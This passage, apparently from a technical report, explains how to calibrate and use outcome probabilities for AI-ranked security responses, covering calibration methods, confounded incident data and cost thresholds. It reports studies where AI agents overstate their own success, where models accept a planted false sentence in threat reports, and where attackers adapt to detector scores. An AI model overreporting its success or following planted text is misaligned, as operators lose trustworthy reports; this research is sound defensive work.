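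3. Repeat until the rates never fall as the score rises.
4. Give each new case the rate of the group its score falls in.

Isotonic regression can correct almost any distortion in which the true probability rises with the score, but it needs more data than fitting a two-parameter curve. It also produces flat steps, so options with different scores may end up tied.

Temperature scaling suits models that choose one label from several. Such a model computes a raw score *z* for each label and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

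*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

1. Collect the raw scores for the past cases.
2. Try different values of *T*, the temperature, and keep the one that makes the correct labels most probable.
3. Divide all new raw scores by that *T*.

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With two labels and *T* = 2, for example, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Temperature never changes the order of the labels. The method suits a system that predicts which action an analyst would pick, but not the hospital's list, because its probabilities need not sum to one.

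In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used two models to estimate whether network traffic was malicious. They applied a Platt-style correction to the first, a simple statistical model, and isotonic regression to the second, a random forest. Random forests often need such a correction, according to *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026). Microsoft's 2024 action recommender was a random forest, so its raw scores would be a poor choice to display as probabilities, even as probabilities that an analyst would take a given action.

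Correcting only the top option's probability can do harm. An organisation mostly learns the results of the responses it carried out, which are the top-ranked ones if operators usually follow the list. Suppose a designer uses those results to lower the probability for isolation from 0.90 to 0.72 but leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Disabling the account then moves into first place at 0.75, a figure that has not been checked.

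Using one curve for the whole list avoids that reversal, but it can adjust scores in a range where the record has no cases. The Platt formula above turns the hospital's 0.90, 0.75 and 0.20 into 0.72, 0.64 and 0.43. The estimated chance that the attack stops while the operator only watches more than doubles, although the record has no cases scored below 0.60.

### Getting a probability from a language model

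The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to state one, such as "confidence: 90%", after its recommendation. Researchers call this stated or verbalised confidence. It works with any model, but the figures cluster at the top of the scale. In Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), more than 97% of them were 80 or higher, which makes it hard to use them to tell good answers from bad.

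A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability that the model will produce that exact wording. "Isolate the server" and "disconnect the host" might describe the same action but get quite different probabilities. Neither probability measures whether the action would stop the attack, which could depend on whether the attacker has a second way in. Some providers also hide token probabilities from customers.

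A designer can also run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This takes more computing time and, as with the planner's repeated simulations, shows only how consistent the model is.

The fourth possibility is a separately trained predictor, a model that learns from past cases to estimate whether the main model's answer will succeed. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, built one from a model's confidence figure and counts of 16 kinds of risky code. This is the only one of these sources that learns directly from results, so it is the most promising for response outcomes, but training it requires a record of those outcomes.

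### Measurements on security tasks

Siddiq and colleagues had three models write 36,000 short programs for 100 tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a test attack. The expected calibration error of the models' stated confidence was 0.25 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. Token probabilities were much worse calibrated, with an error of about 0.80 for the two models that provided them.

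About 34% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure but had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Only about 14% were secure. So at least 70% of the programs with that level of confidence were insecure, even if every secure program was among them.

The study also reports an ECE of nearly zero for agreement across samples, but the "confidence" here is the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the security tests. Because this share is calculated from the same results it is supposed to predict, the low ECE is not encouraging.

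In a harder test, the same models wrote patches for known flaws in real software projects, and the researchers then ran an attack against each patched version. The ECE of stated confidence was between 0.70 and 0.73. Part of this error came from patches that didn't compile, which counted as failures. Among the patches that compiled, the ECE was still about 0.5.

Two studies used largely the same collection of threat intelligence reports, which describe past attacks and who carried them out. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured GPT-4o's token probabilities as it extracted facts from 350 reports. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.13 for attack methods to 0.28 for vulnerability codes. Fine-tuning the model on similar reports reduced this error for vulnerability codes but increased it for the other three kinds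 of fact, so more training on the task does not necessarily improve the probabilities.

Qian repeated the exercise in October 2026 with two inexpensive new models and a stronger one, GPT-6.1-Sol. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 to 0.94, and the stronger model did no better. The strict scoring marked an answer wrong if it gave a vulnerability that the report mentioned only as background, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The figures therefore can't show that models got worse after 2025, but they can be used to compare methods under the same scoring. For vulnerability codes, agreement across five samples had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence.

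Agreement also helped rank answers. On the test reports, the 30% of answers with the most agreement had precision at least ten points above average in all six combinations of model and fact type. But when Qian inserted one sentence that falsely linked a vulnerability to the attack, the two cheaper models accepted the link in 96% and 100% of 45 reports, with high confidence. This matters for response advice because attackers can often write text that ends up in logs.

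*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on alert triage in a simulated company network. The system closed an alert if the model called it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. This removed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached the system.

Those losses could occur even if the confidence figures were well calibrated. If a model receives 1,000 alerts, ten of them real attacks, and closes 891 false alarms and four attacks, it is right in 99.6% of the cases it closes. A stated confidence of 0.99 would then be well calibrated or even slightly too low, although the model has closed 40% of the attacks. When attacks are rare, good calibration on average gives an operator little information about how the model handles them.

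In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) added a second AI agent to challenge each verdict the first proposed, and a third to decide. In one case the first agent was 95% confident that an ordinary email login was an attack, and the third overruled it. Across 1,247 alerts, the challenger rated its objection at 0.8 or more in all 31 cases where the verdict changed, and every change was correct. It rated its objection at 0.2 or less on every other alert, including the roughly 19 that the finished system got wrong, so a weak objection did not mean the verdict was safe.

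Conventional detectors can be far better calibrated. *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.0016 and 0.0004 on two benchmark datasets. Every record in those datasets is labeled as an attack or not, so the detector had plenty of outcomes to learn from. A detector like this could supply the hospital's 0.30, the chance that the attack is real, but not the chance that isolation would stop it.

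### Measurements on AI agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Their estimates of their own success more closely resemble outcome probabilities. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

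| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC | ECE | ECE when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three were badly overconfident and barely able to tell success from failure. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. Platt scaling helped more, reducing the ECE to 0.01. Chance alone would usually produce a larger error on 100 fresh tasks, so the correction would probably do less well on new work. Platt scaling also left the ranking of the estimates unchanged, with an AUROC still close to chance, so the result was much like always guessing the average.

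A response often takes several steps, and calibrated probabilities for each step don't guarantee a calibrated probability for the whole plan. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why with a counterexample and records of real agents. Suppose a plan needs two actions, each with a 90% chance of success. If they fail independently, the plan works 81% of the time. If they always fail in the same incidents, it works 90% of the time, and if they never fail in the same incident, it works 80% of the time. The range widens with more steps, and with ten such actions it runs from 0% to 90%. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than counting the steps taken so far.

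Training a model against results can improve its calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used the Brier score to reward a small model for stating, at each step of a text-based game, a probability close to the eventual result. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A ranked list depends on a similar comparison, between different responses to the same incident.

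### Response outcomes themselves

A late-2026 search of preprints found no study that compares the predicted success of security responses with their results after operators carried them out. The nearest test in security is probably the patching experiment by Siddiq and colleagues, where each model estimated whether its own fix would hold and the fix was then tested with an attack. A tester can run the same attack against any number of patches, but the hospital can't repeat the theft to see whether disabling the account would have worked as well as isolating the server.

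## Why past incidents give misleading outcome data

Anyone who wants outcome probabilities for the hospital's list therefore has to estimate them from past incidents. These estimates can be badly wrong even if every record is accurate, because operators see only the result of the response they chose, and they choose stronger responses for worse attacks.

### The outcome nobody saw

During an incident, an operator may have to choose between isolating a machine and resetting an account by changing its password and ending its open sessions. The operator sees the result of the chosen response but not what the other would have done. Statisticians write the two possible results as *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). As *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explains, researchers cannot calculate the difference between them for a single case, so they estimate averages over many cases.

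Two questions about those averages are easy to confuse:

- Among the incidents where operators isolated the machine, how often did the attack stop? This is P(*Y* = 1 | isolate).
- If operators isolated the machine in every incident, how often would the attack stop? This is P(*Y* = 1 | do(isolate)).

A model trained on ordinary incident records estimates how incidents turn out when operators choose a given response. An operator choosing from a ranked list needs to know how incidents would turn out if that response were imposed on all cases, whatever the operators would have preferred. Causal notation marks an imposed response with "do". The two estimates differ when a confounding factor, such as the severity of the attack, affects both the choice of response and the result. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) describes confounding as the main difficulty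 with data from outside controlled trials.

Sometimes a decision determines whether an outcome can be recorded. In an example from *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) shows that a model trained on such data estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of the outcome for cases with features *X* that a person selected (*D* = 1). This estimate may be far off for cases that were not selected.

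Security teams create similar gaps when they block attacks automatically. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, a router handled about 45% of alerts without a human, for instance by blocking the addresses behind them. Analysts can tell from the logs which alerts the router handled, but not which of those attacks would have failed anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a SOC has records of 100 severe and 100 mild incidents:

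| Response | Severe incidents stopped | Mild incidents stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 56 of 80 (70%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Account reset | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Isolation did better than account reset on both severe and mild incidents, but worse overall, because operators used it mostly on the severe ones. A system that ranked the responses by overall success rate would put account reset first.

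Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to cases that received an unusual response for their type:

1. For each case, estimate the chance that it would receive the response it got. Here a severe incident had a 0.8 chance of isolation and a 0.2 chance of a reset, and a mild one had the reverse.
2. Weight the case by one divided by that chance. Each isolated severe incident counts as 1.25 cases and each isolated mild one as 5, so the 100 isolated incidents stand in for all 200.
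3. Add up the weighted successes and divide by 200.

This gives (56 × 1.25 + 19 × 5) / 200 = 82.5% for isolation and (8 × 5 + 72 × 1.25) / 200 = 65% for account reset. Isolation was five points behind account reset and is now 17.5 points ahead.

In general, for response *a* and *N* cases, the estimate is

(1 / *N*) Σ *Y*ᵢ / *e*ₐ(*X*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the cases that received *a*, and *e*ₐ(*X*ᵢ) is the chance that a case with features *X*ᵢ would receive it.

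The corrected figures still apply only to this mixture of cases. At a site where one incident in five is severe, isolation would stop 90% of incidents and account reset 80%. An operator who knows that the incident is severe should ignore both averages and compare the rates for severe incidents, which are 70% for isolation and 40% for account reset.

### What the correction assumes

The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of response and its result. If this SOC had not recorded severity, every incident would appear to have had a 50% chance of either response. All the weights would be 2, and the method would return the misleading 75% and 80%.

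Analysts probably rely on a good deal that they don't write down. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, some participants confirmed that they had judged an alarm harmless because it felt normal. A designer can't adjust outcome data for reasons that the ticket doesn't record. When decision-makers know more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible values for certain measures of error. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded data account for the selection.

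Each type of case must also have had a real chance of receiving each response, a condition called overlap. Suppose operators had reset the account in only one of the 100 severe incidents. That case would get a weight of 100, half of the total. With the 90% success rate on mild incidents unchanged, the estimated success rate for account reset would be 95% if that one reset had worked and 45% if it had failed. If operators had never tried a reset on a severe incident, there would be no severe-incident outcomes to weight.

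*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that overlap often fails when experts agree, because some cases then have almost no chance of a different decision. Security teams deliberately encourage such agreement. A playbook that requires isolation for every ransomware case may be good practice, but the team then has no record of how a milder response would have worked.

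The third assumption is that the response to one case doesn't affect the result of another, which is often false on a network. Isolating one server may cut off the attacker's route to a second, where a colleague has only reset an account. The reset would then be recorded as a success, even though the isolation stopped the attacker.

Some analysts may isolate machines more readily than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to estimate outcomes when the decision-makers relied on unrecorded factors. For this to work in a SOC, incidents would have to reach analysts more or less at random, and the analysts would have to differ only in the response they choose. If those who isolate more readily also work faster, the comparison would be biased. The paper describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong.

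Assigning responses at random would avoid most of these problems. But *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis on automated response, notes that experiments are costly and often not feasible on live systems. For example, a hospital is unlikely to choose at random whether to isolate its records server.

### Disagreement and missing decisions

The example so far assumes that the SOC labelled every incident correctly, but analysts often disagree about labels, especially about what counts as benign. In Microsoft's 2024 tests, Freitas and Gharib found that 98.7% of the triage model's errors involved the grade "benign positive", which customers use for activity they regard as informational. They blame the lack of a uniform definition, since grading varied both between and within SOCs. When an incident had several grades, Microsoft used the majority grade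 and resolved ties in favour of a real attack, so the training data did not record the disagreement.

Analysts also disagree about real attacks. In one of the six cases that Moosmann and colleagues used, a machine contacted an attacker's control server, and three of the twelve analysts called it a false alarm. In a live SOC, the label would have depended on who was on shift. The researchers' answer key also lists unexpected Windows connection checks as a false alarm, while a footnote describes the same case as a true alarm.

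*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses alerts from a large company's SOC, with its analysts' everyday decisions as labels. Two analysts may label the same alert differently, which the paper treats as a legitimate difference in standards rather than an error. That is reasonable for a system that has to follow the company's practice, but such labels don't establish whether an attack was real.

Most alerts have no recorded response, and the same is true of most incidents in Microsoft's GUIDE dataset. An empty field could mean that an analyst judged the alert harmless, fixed the problem with another tool or never opened the alert. Ndichu and colleagues recommend counting alerts without a decision separately, as an "uninvestigated rate". If a designer labels all of these alerts harmless, the model will learn to treat the ones analysts had no time to investigate as safe.

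Attacks that raise no alert are also missing from the data. Of eleven successful attacks at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, four produced no network alert and were discovered by account owners or other parties and tools. A model trained only on the centre's network alerts would have no data on those four.

### Cases marked as resolved

An incident can also be closed while the attacker is still inside. According to figures from the security vendor Intezer in The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), scans of live memory following 82,000 alerts in 2025 found about 2,600 machines with an active infection. Security software had already reported 51% of those as mitigated.

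The 51%, about 1,300 machines, is a share of the infected machines, not of all machines marked "mitigated". If nearly all of the 82,000 alerts had been marked as mitigated, only about 1.6% of those marks would have been wrong. If a tenth had been, the figure would be 16%. The article doesn't report how many alerts were marked as mitigated, so the actual error rate can't be calculated. Intezer also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells the kind of investigation that finds such infections.

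Government agencies provide independent evidence of this problem. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its British counterpart described Firestarter, a backdoor in Cisco firewalls that survives patches and ordinary reboots (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, attackers put it on a US federal agency's devices before the agency installed Cisco's September 2025 patches. The patches did not remove it, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to reinstall other malware. MeriTalk quotes CISA's conclusion that patching compromised devices "did not necessarily remove an existing threat actor". Anyone recording outcomes that autumn could easily have counted the patches as a success.

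CISA reported in its November 2025 *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* that several organisations wrongly believed they had installed the patches needed to bring their devices up to date.

None of this gives a rate for ordinary company incidents. The nearest independent measurement concerns home devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a standalone check that users could run on their own connection, which notified 171 of them of malware. Of the 67 who checked again at least a day later, 59 (88%) were clean. The other 104 didn't recheck that late, so the share of all 171 who were clean could be from 35%, if all 104 were still infected, to 95%, if none were.

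AI agents can leave the same kind of incomplete repair. *SecRespond* (2026) tests them on cleaning up after staged break-ins. In one scenario, most agents planned to remove the attacker's malware but not to fix the weak password and exploitable service that had let the attacker in. A later check for malware would record a success, even though the attacker could return the same way.

These errors don't cancel out when a designer compares responses, because a response can change both the true result and the evidence of it. *Ground(less) Truth* makes this point about human decisions in general. For example, a machine cut off from the network stops triggering network alerts even if the malware is still on its disk. If the SOC counts the absence of alerts as success, its data will overstate how well isolation works.

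### Moving to a site with fewer real attacks

Suppose a vendor trains a system where 20% of alerts are real attacks and sells it to a hospital where 2% are. An alert that scores 0.90 at the first site needs a lower probability at the second, which the vendor can calculate from the odds:

1. Convert the score to odds: 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.
2. Divide by the odds of a real attack at the old site, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The result, 36, means that the evidence is 36 times as likely to come from a real attack as from a false alarm.
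3. Multiply by the odds at the new site, 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204, to get about 0.73.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.73 / 1.73 = 0.42.

An alert that had a 90% chance of being real at the old site is more likely than not to be false at the hospital. The probability that it is real would be 0.27 if 1% of the hospital's alerts were real and 0.53 if 3% were, so the hospital would first need to label a good number of its own alerts to estimate its base rate.

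The share of incidents that are real often differs between settings. In Microsoft's data, it ranged from 13% to 29% of graded incidents across twelve regions. A 0.90 probability that an incident is real in the region with the highest share would become 0.77 in the region with the lowest. Microsoft trains a separate model for each region, which should remove much of this error, but organisations within a region can also differ.

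The calculation assumes that the same observation is equally strong evidence of an attack in both places. A login from abroad is a weak sign of attack at the supercomputing centre, where researchers connect from other countries, but it could be a much stronger sign at a local hospital. If so, the 36 is wrong too, and the vendor needs labelled alerts from the hospital to replace it.

### Changing attacks and adapting attackers

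Data also go out of date at a single site, because attackers change their methods and defenders change what gets recorded. After attackers used a stolen account for cryptocurrency mining at the supercomputing centre, the SOC wrote new rules, and an alert caught a later case. Chen and colleagues give a contrasting example, in which analysts can safely dismiss alerts about an address they once had to escalate, because the company now blocks it at the edge of its network.

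They measured how well AI triage held up over time by tuning it on 100 alerts of each of four types and testing it on 150 later ones. For suspicious programs running on a machine, the results were:

| Method | Threats caught, earlier alerts | Threats caught, later alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tuning | 81% | 77% |
| GEPA | 80% | 49% |
| ACE | 99% | 58% |
| REFINE | 100% | 81% |

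GEPA and ACE are general methods that use a model's mistakes to improve its instructions. REFINE accepts only instructions that catch every threat among the earlier alerts, so the test required its 100% detection rate. On the other three types of alert, it also caught every later threat.

The untuned model's score fell by only four points, which is within chance for samples of this size. The larger falls therefore probably come mostly from fitting the instructions too closely to 100 old alerts, and less from any change in the attacks. The effect on a SOC is much the same either way, because a system that scored almost perfectly on past cases went on to miss two threats in five. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the alerts the system closes, and retuning the system on recent cases as soon as the sample contains a missed threat.

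Some attackers change their behaviour in response to the system. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, studied detectors that return a shortlist of labels for network traffic, with a cut-off meant to keep the true label on the list at a chosen rate. Attackers can alter features of their traffic, such as the number and size of packets, so Li set the cut-off using traffic with the alterations an attacker was expected to make. This worked until the simulated attacker could query the model's score and adjust the traffic after each answer, which lowered the rate at which the list included the true label by up to 19 percentage points.

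In a further test, scoring only features the attacker couldn't affect stopped all 180 attempts but lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points. Li altered rows of benchmark data, and a real attacker may not be able to make every such change or see the score. Still, the experiment is a reason not to show outsiders exact scores.

### When advice becomes training data

A system that learns from operators' choices will eventually learn from choices it influenced. Copilot Guided Response retrains every week on the actions of customers' analysts, some of whom have seen its recommendations.

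Suppose operators facing a certain kind of incident choose account reset 60% of the time and isolation 40%. A new system always recommends account reset. Four in five operators follow the recommendation, and the rest choose as before. Account reset rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the new records. After retraining, the system gives account reset a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.60, and its measured agreement with operators rises by the same amount, even though nobody has learned anything about which response works better.

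The loop also makes the problem harder to detect. Isolation now appears in 8% of cases instead of 40%, so the earlier correction gives each of those cases a weight of 12.5 instead of 2.5. If every operator followed the advice, there would be no outcomes for isolation. Microsoft's precision threshold of 0.9 offers some protection, because it should hold back most recommendations on which analysts are divided. Freitas and Gharib don't report whether analysts' choices changed after the launch.

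A similar loop occurs in detection rules, where people make the decisions. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst can add an exclusion that stops it from firing in certain circumstances. An excluded event raises no alert from that rule, so the rule's later alerts can't reveal that the exclusion was a mistake. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

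Attackers can exploit many exclusions based on a file's name or location. 64% of these exclusions would apply to any program with a suitable name, which an attacker can choose without special privileges.

A SOC can keep the AI's advice from influencing some of its data by asking operators to record their own choice before they see the ranked list, at least in a sample of cases. It would then know what they would have done without the advice. To learn whether a response the operator didn't choose would have worked, someone still has to try it, which is easiest on mild incidents where the operator has no strong preference.

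## Costs, thresholds and when to give no recommendation

The hospital's operator could not choose a response from outcome probabilities alone, even if they were perfect. Isolating the server is the response most likely to stop the thief, but it also cuts doctors off from patient records, and the probability of stopping the thief doesn't measure that harm.

### Ranking by expected cost

Suppose the disruption costs 40 for isolating the server, 5 for disabling the account and 1 for watching, and an attack that nobody stops costs 100. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios affect the ranking. The hospital pays for the disruption whether or not the attack is real. It suffers the loss only if the attack is real and the response fails, so the expected cost of a response is

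*c* + *π* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *c* is the disruption cost, *π* is the chance that the attack is real (0.30), *p* is the outcome probability and *L* is the loss from an unstopped attack. For isolation this gives 40 + 0.30 × 0.10 × 100 = 43.

| Response option | Chance of stopping an attack | Disruption cost | Expected cost if *L* = 100 | Expected cost if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 0.90 | 40 | 43 | 70 |
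| Disable the account | 0.75 | 5 | 12.5 | 80 |
| Keep watching | 0.20 | 1 | 25 | 241 |

Isolation drops from first place to last with a loss of 100, but comes first again with a loss of 1,000. Watching is the best choice below a loss of about 24, disabling the account between 24 and 778, and isolation above that. The hospital therefore doesn't need a precise figure for the loss. An estimate of 100 could be four times too high or seven times too low without changing the best choice.

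How accurate the probabilities need to be also depends on the stakes. At a loss of 100, disabling the account stays best until its true success rate falls below about 0.33, so the estimate of 0.75 could be far too high without changing the best option. At a loss of 1,000, a true rate of 0.79 instead of 0.75 would put disabling the account ahead of isolation. An error in the chance that the attack is real can matter just as much. If that chance were 0.20, disabling the account would also come out ahead, at a cost of 55 against 60 for isolation, with the same outcome probabilities.

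Someone has to set the costs used to rank responses. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party rated the machines on a test network from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Shutting down a machine's application carries a penalty equal to the machine's availability rating, and restricting its network access carries half that penalty. The researchers assumed the one-half fraction, and a different one could reverse a close ranking. Averaging losses also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 the same as a certain loss of 100, which a hospital may not accept if the larger loss includes harm to patients.

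### Reversible actions and waiting for evidence

In the cyber range, a response keeps costing the defender for as long as it stays in force, which favours actions that an operator can undo. Suppose isolation costs 4 an hour for ten hours, and an investigation can recognise a false alarm after one hour. Isolation then costs 40 in a real attack but only 4 in a false alarm, and its expected cost at a loss of 100 falls from 43 to 17.8. If disabling the account still costs 5, isolation would become the better option at a loss of about 218 instead of 778. Wiping the server doesn't allow this saving, because reconnecting it doesn't restore the data.

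The operator could also investigate before acting. No evidence can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information, which *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes as how much better decisions would be, on average, if the truth were known. An operator who knew whether the hospital's attack was real would disable the account in a real attack, at an expected cost of 30, and keep watching in a false alarm, at a cost of 1. The average cost would be 9.7, compared with 12.5 for disabling the account straight away, so perfect information is worth 2.8. With a loss of 1,000, it is worth 27.3.

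Higher stakes also make delay more harmful. In both cases, waiting for perfect information stops being worthwhile once the delay lowers the chance of stopping a real attack by about nine percentage points. Real evidence is imperfect, so the tolerable delay is shorter.

In *Gather or Act?*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) measured how often waiting is the better choice in a simulated chemical plant. The incidents were equipment faults, not attacks, so the figures don't apply directly to a SOC. In the main example, a group of sensor readings freezes. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or an input module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes, whereas the wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards a shutdown.

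Gathering evidence first was the best choice in 15.5% of these ambiguous decisions. In a set with more high-stakes cases, it was best in 33.1% of ambiguous decisions where the plant had no backup channel for the readings.

Such figures depend heavily on the scoring method. If a simulator replays every action with the true cause fixed, the right repair is nearly always among the options, so investigating looks like wasted time. Under that scoring, gathering evidence scored best in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions, ambiguous or not. Mohammadi Ruzbahani instead replayed the ambiguous cases under both possible causes and weighted the results by how likely each cause was. A SOC that reviews old incidents with the cause already known could easily teach its system to undervalue investigation in the same way.

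*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares waiting, defending and resetting the system. If defending costs enough relative to a reset, the lowest-cost policy can be to wait and reset after a successful attack, even if the defence almost always works. This is especially so when attacks are frequent. The policy makes sense for a replaceable web server but not for a system that holds patient files, because a reset can't undo their theft.

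### When to escalate an alert

Triage often involves a simpler choice between escalating an alert and closing it. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the attack is real. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and closing has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

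If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The hospital's alarm, at 0.30, is well above it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tried this threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network records. They compared it with two rules that used uncalibrated probabilities and higher thresholds:

| Model | Escalate if | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
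| Logistic regression | raw *p* ≥ 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | raw *p* ≥ 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | calibrated *p* ≥ 1/11 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | raw *p* ≥ 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | raw *p* ≥ 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | calibrated *p* ≥ 1/11 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based threshold cut the total cost by 83% for one model and 93% for the other, compared with the 0.5 rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as three screen designs, with the 0.7 rule representing analysts who trust a raw confidence figure too much. Their simulation supports the threshold, but it doesn't show how analysts respond to a display because they tested no people. Their study with 40 participants is still only planned.

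Part of the improvement is built in, because the total cost uses the same ten-to-one ratio as the threshold. The paper describes the 0.7 rule as worse than the 0.5 rule, but the 0.7 rule had a slightly lower total cost for the random forest. A safety rule also escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even if it falls below the threshold. This rule has no effect when the threshold is 0.09, because every alert in that range is already above it.

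An operator can compare a benchmark probability with the 1/11 threshold only after correcting that probability for the site's base rate. If 1% of the site's alerts are real and half the benchmark's records are attacks, a benchmark probability of about 0.91 corresponds to a true probability of 1/11 at the site.

The formula also assumes that analysts have time for every escalated alert. When the queue is full, a false alarm not only uses analysts' time but also delays a case that may be real. If that delay doubles the cost of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

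### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

Cost thresholds need calibrated probabilities, which are rare for security responses. A conformal method can work with any score. It sets a cut-off from past cases so that a chosen error rate is not exceeded, provided new cases resemble the past ones. In their 2026 method, Hammar and colleagues use one to decide when a language model should recommend nothing:

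1. As in the 2025 planner, the model proposes *N* candidate actions and predicts *T*ᵢ, the time remaining after each.
2. The system calculates a consistency score, where *T̄* is the average prediction and *β* was 0.9 in the tests:

 *λ* = exp(−(*β* / *N*) Σ (*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²)

3. If *λ* exceeds the cut-off, the system recommends the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.
4. After abstaining, it collects feedback on the action it would have recommended, for example from a security expert or a trial on a virtual copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the model's prompt and starts again.

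To set the cut-off, the researchers collected 100 cases in which the action the system would have recommended didn't shorten the expected recovery. For a 5% limit, the method sorts their consistency scores and takes the 96th lowest as the cut-off, so at most four of the 100 would have passed. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.9.

Recovery took 12.02 actions on average across 25 incidents from the same four datasets as the 2025 planner. This was 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, again the best of the frontier models. The paper's "up to 30%" reduction is relative to weaker models such as o3. Without abstention, the rate of useless actions rose from 2% to 6%.

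The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Its model received written explanations of why a proposed action would or wouldn't work, while the frontier models did not. The count of recovery actions also excludes the time spent collecting that feedback. The system made 2.24 feedback requests on average, about half of them unnecessary.

The consistency score is poorly suited to ranked lists. With three candidates and a cut-off of 0.9, the system makes a recommendation only if the longest and shortest predicted times differ by less than 0.84 of an action. In the paper's example, the model predicts that isolating a database server, blocking an address and updating the firewall would leave 10, 12 and 11 actions still to take, respectively. All three are effective, but the score is only 0.55. The hospital's predicted times of 7, 9 and 12 steps would score 0.02.

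The system would therefore abstain whenever one option was clearly better than the others, which is when a ranking is most useful. The score makes more sense for a model that tries three times to name the same next step. Hammar and colleagues note that their proof works with any consistency score, so a designer could replace this one.

### How many of the recommended actions are useless

The guarantee limits how often a useless action is recommended, but not the share of recommended actions that are useless, which an operator reading the screen would want to know.

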